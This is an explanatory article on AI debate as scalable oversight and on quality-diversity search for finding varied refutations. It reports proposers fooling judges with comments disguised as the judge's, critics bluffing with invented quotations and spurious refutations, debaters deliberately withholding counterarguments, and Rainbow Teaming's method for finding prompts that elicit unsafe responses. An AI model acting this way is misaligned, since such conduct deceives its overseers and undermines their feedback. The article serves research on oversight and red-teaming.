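# Quality-diversity and novelty search for finding varied refutations in AI debate

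## Why does debate depend on finding refutations?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI models on questions whose answers human supervisors cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer before a judge, who may be a person or another model, and the verdict sets each debater's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that their overseers lack the time or skill to check.

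Debate relies on the opponent to catch wrong answers. If one debater gives a wrong answer, the other earns reward by exposing the flaw, and the judge only has to follow the explanation. This works only if the opponent finds the flaw, but ordinary training can settle on a few kinds of objection that happen to earn reward. Two families of search methods with roots in evolutionary computation might help. Quality-diversity search rewards both variety and success, while novelty search rewards variety alone.

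### The debate game

In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. After training, users need only the opening answer, because the argument that follows serves to produce the reward.

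Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them makes a statement that the judge can assess and the other cannot answer. The debaters follow only one line of argument, but if both choose their statements well, that line is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

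A single model can play both sides of a debate, which is called self-play. Irving and colleagues were encouraged by Go and chess, where self-play had produced superhuman programs. Self-play also keeps the debaters equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

Recent experiments often have a proposer give and defend an answer while a critic attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one model in both roles, using a weaker, fixed judge. They sample eight verdicts on each exchange. The proposer's reward is r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it helped only when the critic could tell right answers from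 wrong ones better than the judge could alone.

A used-car sale has the same three roles. The seller claims that the car is in good order, a mechanic looks for faults, and a buyer who knows little about cars decides whom to believe. If the mechanic reports worn brake discs and the discs are worn, the report is a refutation, a critique that identifies a real flaw in a claim or its argument. If the mechanic instead points to harmless surface rust and convinces the buyer that the chassis is about to fail, the report is a spurious refutation, which persuades the judge (here, the buyer) of a flaw that isn't there. A mechanic who is paid whenever the sale falls through earns the same fee for either one.

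### Why honesty should win, and where the argument needs a finder

The case for debate starts from perfect players. Write H for the judge, treated as a procedure that runs in a reasonable time, and take a debate of only two statements. Alice says x, Bob replies y, and H(q, x, y) = 1 means that the judge sides with Alice on question q. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Now suppose that each wrong answer has at least one reply that would bring the judge to reject it. A perfect Bob gives that reply, so Alice loses whenever she is wrong, and her best policy is to give an answer that nobody can refute.

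Longer debates let the same judge settle harder problems. If the debaters play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single debater's answer can settle only the problems in NP, whose solutions come with a short proof. Irving and his co-authors offer these results as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and no practical training method will solve all of PSPACE.

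In one of their examples, Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice divides it in the same way, Bob again names a false part, and they continue until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty halvings, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

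But Bob must pick a false half every time. If he once challenges a half that Alice has counted correctly, she can defend everything she says after that, and the false total stands. The formula expresses this requirement with ∀y, where y ranges over all possible replies. But training covers only the replies that the critic actually makes, so a wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one if all its refutations lie outside that set.

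Irving and his co-authors base the usefulness of debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They also describe how training could go in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest and lose the skill of pointing out lies because there are none to point out, and then one returns to lying and wins for a while.

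*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a wrong answer survives permanently. The example is a game with one question and two possible answers, 0 and 1. The proposer names an answer and picks one of two arguments, and the opponent replies with 0 or 1. If the proposer picks the strong argument, the verdict is the true answer whatever the opponent replies. If it picks the weak argument, the verdict is the opponent's reply. The proposer does not know which argument is strong, so it chooses an answer and an argument at random and keeps that pair until it loses.

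The proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument with probability 1/4. An opponent could then win at once by contradicting it, but one that always repeats the proposer's answer never wins, so the proposer never changes what it says and is wrong in every round. The expected number of errors over T rounds is therefore at least T/4, compared with at most 1.5 if the opponent always contradicts. Lechner and colleagues use this example to argue for a different way of scoring the debaters. The example is artificial, because an opponent with only two replies and a reward for winning would soon try the other one, whereas language models have far more replies to try.

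### How training can miss a refutation

Debate trains models by reinforcement learning. For each claim, the critic writes a batch of critiques, the judge scores them, and the update makes high-scoring critiques more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A critique that the critic doesn't write gets no score, however well it would have done. Exploration failure happens when a model never tries a strategy that would have earned reward, and so never learns it.

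If a kind of critique has probability p each time the model writes one, the chance that it appears at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for the chance of at least one correct answer, and starts from a training recipe with 16 samples per problem. Suppose the objection that a proof divides by a quantity which might be zero has probability 0.001. With 16 critiques per claim, it would appear for only about 1.6% of claims (1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 0.016).

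At that rate, the objection still appears about 160 times in a run of 10,000 claims, but it should win only when the proof has that flaw. Suppose one claim in a hundred has the flaw, and the critic raises the objection no more often there than elsewhere. Then the objection appears for only one or two of the 100 claims where it would be correct. A competent judge rejects it every other time, and training teaches the critic to avoid it. A critic that reads the proofs with some understanding will do better, because it will raise the objection more often where it applies, but how much better has to be measured.

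The probability of an untried critique can also fall while other critiques collect rewards, because a model's probabilities must add up to one. Liu and colleagues work out when this happens for a single update to the choice of a single token, the word fragment that a language model writes at each step. Sampling a correct token and rewarding it always adds to the total probability of correct tokens, and so does sampling an incorrect one and penalising it. The tokens that nobody sampled contribute a further term:

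S × (Q₊U₋ − Q₋U₊).

S is the net reward of the sampled tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the sums of squared probabilities over the unsampled correct and incorrect tokens. When S is positive, the update lowers the probabilities of unsampled tokens, whether correct or incorrect. If the unsampled probability is concentrated on correct tokens, the term is negative and works against the gains from sampling.

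The term shrinks as the number of samples grows. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, some correct tokens lost probability when batches were small, but none did when batches were very large. A real model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped improving with 16 samples per problem, then improved again with 512. With 512 samples, the objection from the example would appear for about 40% of claims, though in debate each additional critique also needs a verdict. The derivation covers one token and one update, so applying it to whole critiques is an inference.

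Measurements on language models don't settle how large the effect is. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A small k measures reliability, and a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. In one run on a 14-billion-parameter model, the practitioner report *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points after training, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports large gains up to 16 attempts and smaller ones beyond that when training with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each sample against the others drawn for the same problem. Its analysis implies that improving pass@N requires training to raise the probability of solutions that start at around 1/N, which small batches seldom contain.

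*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports more favourable results for reinforcement learning on factual recall. Training made rare correct answers more likely, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones at every number of attempts up to 64. The gap narrowed towards 256 attempts, which suggests that the untrained models could already reach many of the same answers with enough tries. All of this work scored answers against known solutions, so it doesn't show how well a critic would do before a fallible judge.

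Self-play does not guarantee finding the missing strategy. In theory, idealised versions converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play, fell well short of that. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train it. These opponents lose to amateurs, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

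Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. When they blocked that trick and trained again, they found a different attack, which captures large ring-shaped groups of stones. They observe that self-play tends to fix the weaknesses that are easy to find and leave the harder ones. A model that plays both proposer and critic could similarly have the same blind spot in both roles, though a result from Go is only suggestive for arguments in words.

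### Three reasons for a missing refutation

The transcript alone rarely shows why a wrong claim went unrefuted. One possible reason is exploration failure, in which the critic is able to write a winning refutation but has never tried it. More varied attempts could fix this.

A model may also avoid a winning strategy on purpose so that training will not reinforce it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this exploration hacking in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their example is a debater that holds back good counterarguments because it does not want humans to know about them. They suspect that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the best play through debate training, but admit that this ranking is mostly a hunch. They list accidentally getting stuck at a local optimum as a separate danger, and say they have no good evidence that this won't happen.

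Both debaters may also know that an argument contains a flaw but lack the computing power to find it, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes. For example, a large program might fail for a reason that neither its author nor its reviewer can find. This problem did not arise in the original theory of debate, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

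Searching for varied refutations helps most when the critic model has missed a refutation because it never tried it. The search might also help when the model deliberately avoids a refutation, if something else decides what to try next, but the model would still write the critiques and could write them badly. It does not help when no practical search can reach the flaw, and any remedy then has to come from the rules of the debate. If a separate search finds a refutation, that proves the flaw could be found, but not whether the model overlooked the refutation or withheld it.

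### Keeping many good solutions

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and differ from one another in chosen ways, whereas most optimisation looks for one best solution. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, describe a collection that covers as many types of solution as possible and holds the best of each, and *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) still defines the field in much the same way. A new solution competes with the stored solution of its type, or is added if the collection has none of that type. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to finding different faults in trained systems, a task similar to the critic's.

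The mechanic could work this way too, by keeping a rack with one pocket for each part of the car and storing the best fault report so far on each part in its pocket. The part of the car is the descriptor, the feature by which solutions are sorted, and the rack is the archive, the grid of stored solutions. Without the rack, the mechanic might check little besides the tyres once worn tyres have stopped a few sales. Because each part has its own pocket, a rough first report on the wiring doesn't have to beat a polished report on the tyres, and the mechanic can improve it later. An empty pocket for the brakes shows where to look next, but it could mean either that the brakes are sound or that nobody has examined them properly.

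## Do trained critics overlook kinds of flaw?

Critics trained through debate tend to settle on a few kinds of objection. Whether this makes them overlook other flaws is less clear, because no published study appears to have counted how many real flaws of each kind they find. The most detailed evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who measured how debate affected the proposer and also examined what the critic had learned to write.

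### Debate training on competition mathematics

The model that played both roles was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues did not use the known answers in debate training, only to check how often the proposer and the judge were right. The judge model could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

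The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. It peaked at 77.3% when a program rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between no critic and that limit (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The gain is small and rests on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the program.

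The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the proposer had learned to fool the judge with comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones changed little.

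### What the critic learned to write

The critic developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims the proposer had not justified, and the judge found these critiques convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, for instance whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

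In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of a product. Its argument involved three ratios, the solutions of a cubic equation. The proposer showed that their sum had to be at least about 3.62, then calculated the product as if the sum could equal 3.62. The critic replied that at this value the cubic has only one real solution, so no such ratios exist. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the proposer's answer was right, but the critic claimed the proposer had misused the condition for a geometric sequence. The judge checked the derivation and rejected the critique.

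Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic behaved the same way by the end under both, because its reward, 1 − r, credited only rejections.

The number of strategies depends on how finely the critiques are sorted, so finding only two does not necessarily mean the critic's repertoire is narrow. "An unjustified step" covers both the impossible sum in the example above and a division by a quantity that might be zero. Kenton and colleagues did not sort the critiques any further or compare them with the flaws in the solutions, so their description does not show what the critic missed.

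They did measure when the critic stopped improving, by pairing proposers and critics from different points in training. During roughly the first quarter of training, later critics beat the same proposer more often than earlier critics did. After that, the critic did not improve consistently, although the proposer kept getting better until training was about 40% complete. Win rates cannot show whether the critic had stopped exploring by then or had already learned every kind of critique that this judge would reward.

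The game's rules also restricted what the critic could write. It was told to identify the single error that changed the outcome, so a solution with several flaws would receive at most one refutation per debate. Kenton and colleagues also penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In earlier trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might also exclude substantive critiques and so let subtle flaws through.

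### How the judge shapes the critic's habits

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, after which it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic came to rely mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and it put its accusations in bold and capitals. Nearly all of its valid critiques concerned copying errors. The policy model and the problems were the same as before, so the narrower range of critiques seems to come from what the weakened judge would reward.

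Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by another team that also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious refutations, condemning solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were correct. When it had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With a stronger judge, the critic developed the same habit more slowly.

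The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team had to handicap it by limiting the length of its reasoning. It may also help explain the critic's behaviour, since a critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real flaws to report but still earns reward only when the judge rejects a solution. If so, the critic behaved this way because there were few flaws to find, and a search for more varied refutations would not have found many valid ones.

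Models also invent flaws when nobody trains them to win debates. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studies pairs of models in which one solves a problem and the other reviews the solution. In one case, the solver had correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer cited a theorem about triangles to argue that some of the circles might coincide, and the solver changed its answer to 7. The paper's examples were chosen for clarity, so they do not show how often this happens.

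Kenton and colleagues mostly do not mind what the critic says as long as the proposer's answers improve, because users see only those answers. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who must make the strongest case regardless of guilt. This is a better reason to tolerate bluffs than missed flaws, because a proposer can still improve while its critic bluffs, as the concurrent experiment found, but cannot learn from a flaw that nobody points out.

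### Finding a flaw or convincing the judge

The critic might do badly because it cannot find flaws or because it cannot convince the judge of them. To partly separate these explanations, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using known answers to set its reward. In one version, the critic earned reward for classifying each solution correctly, without the judge. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

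The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including solutions to problems outside its training set, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. This suggests that the judge is the bottleneck, since the critic can recognise a wrong solution but often fails to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may too rarely change its first assessment, but they don't choose between these explanations.

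Noisy verdicts would affect training differently from verdicts that don't depend on the critique. Suppose a real refutation raises the chance that the judge rejects a wrong solution from 50% to 60%. The average of eight verdicts has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18), so a useless critique will often score higher than the refutation. Over many critiques, though, refutations will score higher on average. If the judge instead gives the same verdict whatever the critic writes, every critique of that solution earns the same reward, and the critic learns nothing from them, however many it tries.

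Stubbornness is a plausible explanation, and it fits the contrast between human and AI judges in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). It would seriously affect debate because, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

However, the test doesn't require the critic to locate the flaw. A critic can classify a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing the final answers, without learning where the proposer went wrong. A critic that has to convince the judge usually needs to identify the flaw as well. If it learns slowly, the cause may be its failure to locate or explain the flaw rather than a problem with the judge.

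Research on other kinds of critic supports this distinction. *LEDGE* (2026) tests a model that checks generated images for errors such as misplaced objects. The model could usually tell whether an image needed correcting, but it was much less reliable at identifying the error. *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) trains critics in two stages because it treats the two skills as separate. The first stage rewards the critic for telling good answers from bad ones. The second rewards it for feedback that helps another model improve an answer, while maintaining the skill from the first stage.

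An expert could settle the matter by reading the critiques from cases where the judge accepted a wrong solution. If most of them named a real flaw, the judge would be at fault; otherwise, the critic would have failed to find one. Kenton and colleagues did not examine the critiques from this test, and they caution that the rewards in its two versions are not directly comparable.

The judge still looks like the more immediate obstacle in these experiments. It rewarded length until the researchers limited how long critiques could be, and when weakened, it rewarded invented quotations. If a search for varied critiques turned up a new refutation, this judge might not reward it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* likewise found that judges had to treat a criticism as something to check rather than accept it on the critic's authority. But the evidence doesn't rule out that critics fail to find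 flaws, and both problems could occur at once.

Training the critic seems worthwhile. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic instead of one that learned alongside the proposer, and the results were no better than with no critic. Wu et al. (2026) likewise report in *RLAC* that critics that keep learning are more effective than fixed ones for factual writing and code. Neither result shows whether the trained critics found more kinds of flaw or became better at reporting the same ones.

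### Training on prover-estimator debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a different form of debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. One model, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken and breaks it up in turn. When a claim is simple enough, a stronger model decides whether it is true. In this form of debate, the prover searches for errors in the estimator's probabilities.

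The questions were about long stories, and the two debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter language model. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). They trained the prover by reinforcement learning to expose the estimator's mistakes and reach correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. An 8-billion-parameter version, which took four days to train, did no better.

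Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. The second claim goes beyond their evidence. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100, and sampled just three debates per claim each time. A strategy the prover used once in a hundred attempts would have appeared for only about 3% of claims. They also had no set of arguments with known hidden flaws, so they could not measure whether the prover or the estimator overlooked any. The experiment shows that a debater can fail to learn to find errors at all, which is a different problem from learning to find only some kinds.

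### Unused evidence in human debates

People also leave good arguments unused. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held 154 debates about science fiction stories. Most of the participants had debated competitively. Both debaters had read the story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted.

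Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues then looked at why judges got the other debates wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story when it was needed. An accuracy of 84% means judges got only about 24 or 25 debates wrong, so 46% is roughly eleven debates.

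A misjudged debate could have more than one cause. In 38% of the misjudged debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge ended the debate after a single round. Some honest debaters may therefore have had no chance to use their best evidence. Others may have overlooked it or thought it weak, and the figures do not separate these cases. Michael and colleagues examined only the misjudged debates, so it is unknown how often honest debaters left evidence unused and still won.

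These debates took place before most work on training language models to debate. They show that debaters who have read the whole source and have a strong incentive to win can still fail to use a decisive piece of evidence. They provide little evidence about whether people miss particular kinds of evidence, because Michael and colleagues sorted the mistakes by who made them and how, not by the kind of evidence missed.

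### How many flaws of each kind?

The narrow habits seen in the debate experiments are only indirect evidence of missed flaws. Recall, the share of the flaws present that a critic finds, measures this directly when calculated separately for each kind of flaw. Research on automated reviewing comes closest to providing that measurement.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in scientific papers and counts how many of them AI reviewers find. A language model writes each error, and automatic checks discard changes that look like typing mistakes or do no harm. A reviewer gets credit only if it quotes the altered passage and explains the planted error. The main results cover 24 papers from eight fields. The table gives recall for one model, GPT-5.5, with a single prompt and with OpenAIReview, a reviewing system that keeps a running summary as it reads.

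| Kind of planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or interpretation | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local slip in the mathematics, such as a changed sign | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The better system had an overall recall of 71.6% but missed more than half of the local slips. Compared with the single prompt, it found more of the errors that require context but barely more of the slips. The figures are imprecise, since the 95% interval for OpenAIReview's recall on local slips runs from about 34% to 61%. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 clearly valid. The doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and false empirical claims.

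The pattern doesn't simply carry over to debate. These reviewers did worst on local slips, but almost all the valid critiques from the critic that faced a weakened judge were about copying errors. The flaws a critic overlooks seem to depend on the model, the instructions and the reward, so a general list of hard-to-find flaws would be of limited use.

Different models also found different errors. Together, the models that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* tested with OpenAIReview caught 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than the best model alone. Other current models can therefore catch many of the errors that the best one missed, which is encouraging for attempts to find more varied refutations. But recall does not count false alarms, which also add up when several reviewers are pooled. Users of a public version of the system marked down 283 comments, and 109 of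 those flagged something that was not a problem.

*PRISM* (2026) compares AI and human reviewers by the severity of the flaws they find. The most thorough AI system found 64% of the critical flaws and 47% of the minor ones, compared with 31% and 25% for human reviewers. A critical flaw can be of any kind, so these figures would not show whether reviewers overlook one kind of error.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) trained a critic on computer code and sorted errors into seven kinds. With the critic's help, fewer bugs of every kind remained in the finished programs. The largest relative drop, 34%, was in errors involving imported code and its interfaces, which the critic also flagged most reliably. These drops were measured after repair, so they depend on both the critic's ability to find bugs and the programmer model's ability to fix them. The critic's training also relied on the results of running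 the code, which leaves much less room for bluffing than a judge's opinion does.

Researchers could test whether debate training creates blind spots by planting known kinds of flaws in solutions and measuring the same critic's recall for each kind before and after training. If recall fell for one kind, training would have made the critic worse at finding it. If recall was low both times, the critic may never have tried that kind of critique, or it may lack the ability to find the flaw.

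## How does an archive search find varied failures?

The mechanic's rack of fault reports works much like MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* and tried on neural networks and robots. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a language model misbehave. The experiments in that paper show which parts of the search matter. Applying those results to refutations is an inference, because a prompt that a model handles badly differs from a flaw in an argument.

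### MAP-Elites step by step

The user supplies two functions. The fitness function f(x) gives the quality of a solution x, and the descriptor function d(x) gives the features that decide where x belongs. (Mouret and Clune write b(x) for the second.) If there are two features and each has a few possible ranges, the archive is a grid with one cell for each combination. The algorithm generates some random solutions, puts them in their cells, and then repeats four steps:

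1. Select a filled cell at random and take its elite, x.
2. Mutate a copy of x at random to get a new solution, x′.
3. Evaluate x′ by working out f(x′) and d(x′).
4. Replace the elite in cell d(x′) with x′ if the cell is empty or x′ has the higher fitness. Otherwise, discard x′.

Each elite is equally likely to become a parent, however low its fitness. Conventional evolutionary methods usually favour the fittest solutions, which is one reason they tend to settle on a single type.

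Two numbers describe the state of an archive. Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number of all cells, and it ignores how good the solutions are. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' fitnesses,

QD-score = Σ f(x_c),

where c runs over the filled cells and x_c is the elite in cell c. As long as fitness is positive, the QD-score rises whenever the search fills a new cell or improves an old one.

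Suppose the solutions are paper aeroplanes and fitness is the distance they fly. The descriptors are wingspan (narrow, medium or wide) and weight (light, medium or heavy), which gives nine cells. The archive starts with three random designs: a narrow, light plane that flies 6 metres; a plane of medium span and medium weight that flies 9 metres; and a wide, heavy plane that flies 4 metres.

| Iteration | Parent | New plane | Outcome | Coverage | QD-score |
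|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 3/9 | 19 |
| 1 | Narrow, light, 6 m | Medium span, light, 5 m | Fills an empty cell | 4/9 | 24 |
| 2 | Medium span, medium weight, 9 m | Medium span, medium weight, 8 m | Discarded | 4/9 | 24 |
| 3 | Medium span, light, 5 m | Medium span, medium weight, 12 m | Replaces the 9 m plane | 4/9 | 27 |

In the first iteration, widening the wings produces a plane that flies 5 metres, which is worse than its parent, but the archive keeps it because its cell was empty. In the third, adding a paper clip to that plane's nose produces the longest flight so far. A search that kept only the best plane would have discarded the wide-winged plane in the first iteration. That plane is a stepping stone, a stored solution that yields a good solution of another kind when modified.

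### Evidence from the first experiments

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with other search methods, giving each the same number of evaluations. In one test, small neural networks had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The archive sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than the other methods and filled them with better networks. It also found the best single network, beating a conventional evolutionary search that aimed only at accuracy. Mouret and Clune think aiming only at accuracy misdirects the search on this task because the route to the best networks passes through worse ones.

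A second test, on simulated soft robots that had to travel as far as possible in ten seconds, gave more mixed results. MAP-Elites again covered much more of the grid, but its best robot was not significantly better than the other methods' best. In the cells each method filled, MAP-Elites' robots fell further short of the best known robot for the cell, because it spread the same number of trials over far more cells. A critic with a fixed number of attempts would face the same trade-off between trying more kinds of refutation and improving each one. Mouret and Clune called all their results preliminary, and some of the robot runs had not finished when they published.

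Mouret and Clune also traced where the elites came from. Most descended from a parent in the same region of the grid, but many of the best had a parent some distance away. The lineages of four elites picked at random spanned large parts of the grid. They also cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions than a separate search for each cell. Both results support the idea that solutions of one kind help the search find solutions of another.

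An empty cell may mean that no solution of that kind exists or that the search missed it, which makes coverage hard to calculate. Mouret and Clune wanted to divide the number of filled cells by the number that could be filled. Nobody knew that second number, so they used the number of cells that at least one run of any method had filled. Their coverage figures therefore compare the methods with one another but can't show whether every method missed some kind of solution.

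Mouret and Clune add that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when you can aim directly at a cell, since you could then work through the cells one by one. A robot designer can't do this, because they find out what a robot weighs only after changing its blueprint. But someone using a language model can ask for a short question about history and will usually get one. The case for an archive of text therefore depends largely on whether old solutions lead to better new ones than the model would write from scratch.

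### How Rainbow Teaming adapts the search

Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that led a target model to give unsafe responses. Their grid combined ten kinds of harm with ten styles of prompt, so a full archive held 100 prompts. One iteration works as follows:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random as the parent. It separately picks the cell that the new prompt should fill, favouring cells whose elites are weak.
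2. A language model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the new cell's kind of harm and once to fit its style.
3. A filter discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target model responds to the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this response with the response to the cell's current elite, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

MAP-Elites mutates a solution and then measures which cell it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before mutating. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing first. They don't need a classifier to sort the prompts, which avoids classification mistakes. The search also covers whole categories of prompts that the rewriting model would otherwise rarely produce, and it spends less time on cells that already hold effective prompts.

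The drawback is that the search never checks whether a new prompt fits its cell's label, and the rewriting model may not follow its instructions exactly. One of the two classifiers that later scored the archives checked the kind of harm, but not the style. In an archive of refutations, a critique in the cell for circular reasoning might be about a different flaw, and the number of filled cells would then overstate the variety.

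The preference for weak cells can be very strong. The probability of choosing cell z is proportional to

e^(−F(z)/t),

where F(z) is the fitness of the cell's elite and t controls how much the difference matters. (The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, but its own comment and the main text both say that the search favours low fitness.) Samvelyan and colleagues set t to 0.1. At that value, the search is about 1,100 times as likely to choose a cell with fitness 0.2 as one with fitness 0.9 (e^7 ≈ 1,100). A safety classifier supplies F, which only guides the choice of cell, while the judge's comparisons decide which prompt stays.

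This preference works well when every cell has a good solution to find, as in the safety experiments, where the archives filled with effective prompts. But a particular proof may contain no circular reasoning at all. The same rule would then keep sending the critic back to the circular-reasoning cell, where it could find only spurious critiques.

### Which parts of the search matter?

After 2,000 iterations against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe. For two other small models, the figure was 98%. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparisons between versions of the search are more useful, because they show how much each part of the search contributes.

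Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full search with two restricted versions. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. The other reused stored prompts, but only to produce new ones for the same cell. The full search did better than both, though the paper shows the results as curves without exact figures. Reusing old prompts therefore helped, and so did carrying them from one cell to another.

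In a separate application, the search looked for trivia questions that a small model answered wrongly and a larger one answered better. For instance, when asked about the ship in *Moby-Dick*, the small model named the USS Enterprise. The search sorted the questions into cells by topic, question word and length. A question that met the criteria got a fitness of 1. A question that failed got 0.1 if its cell was empty, so that the search could build on it later. If the cell was already occupied, the search discarded the failed question.

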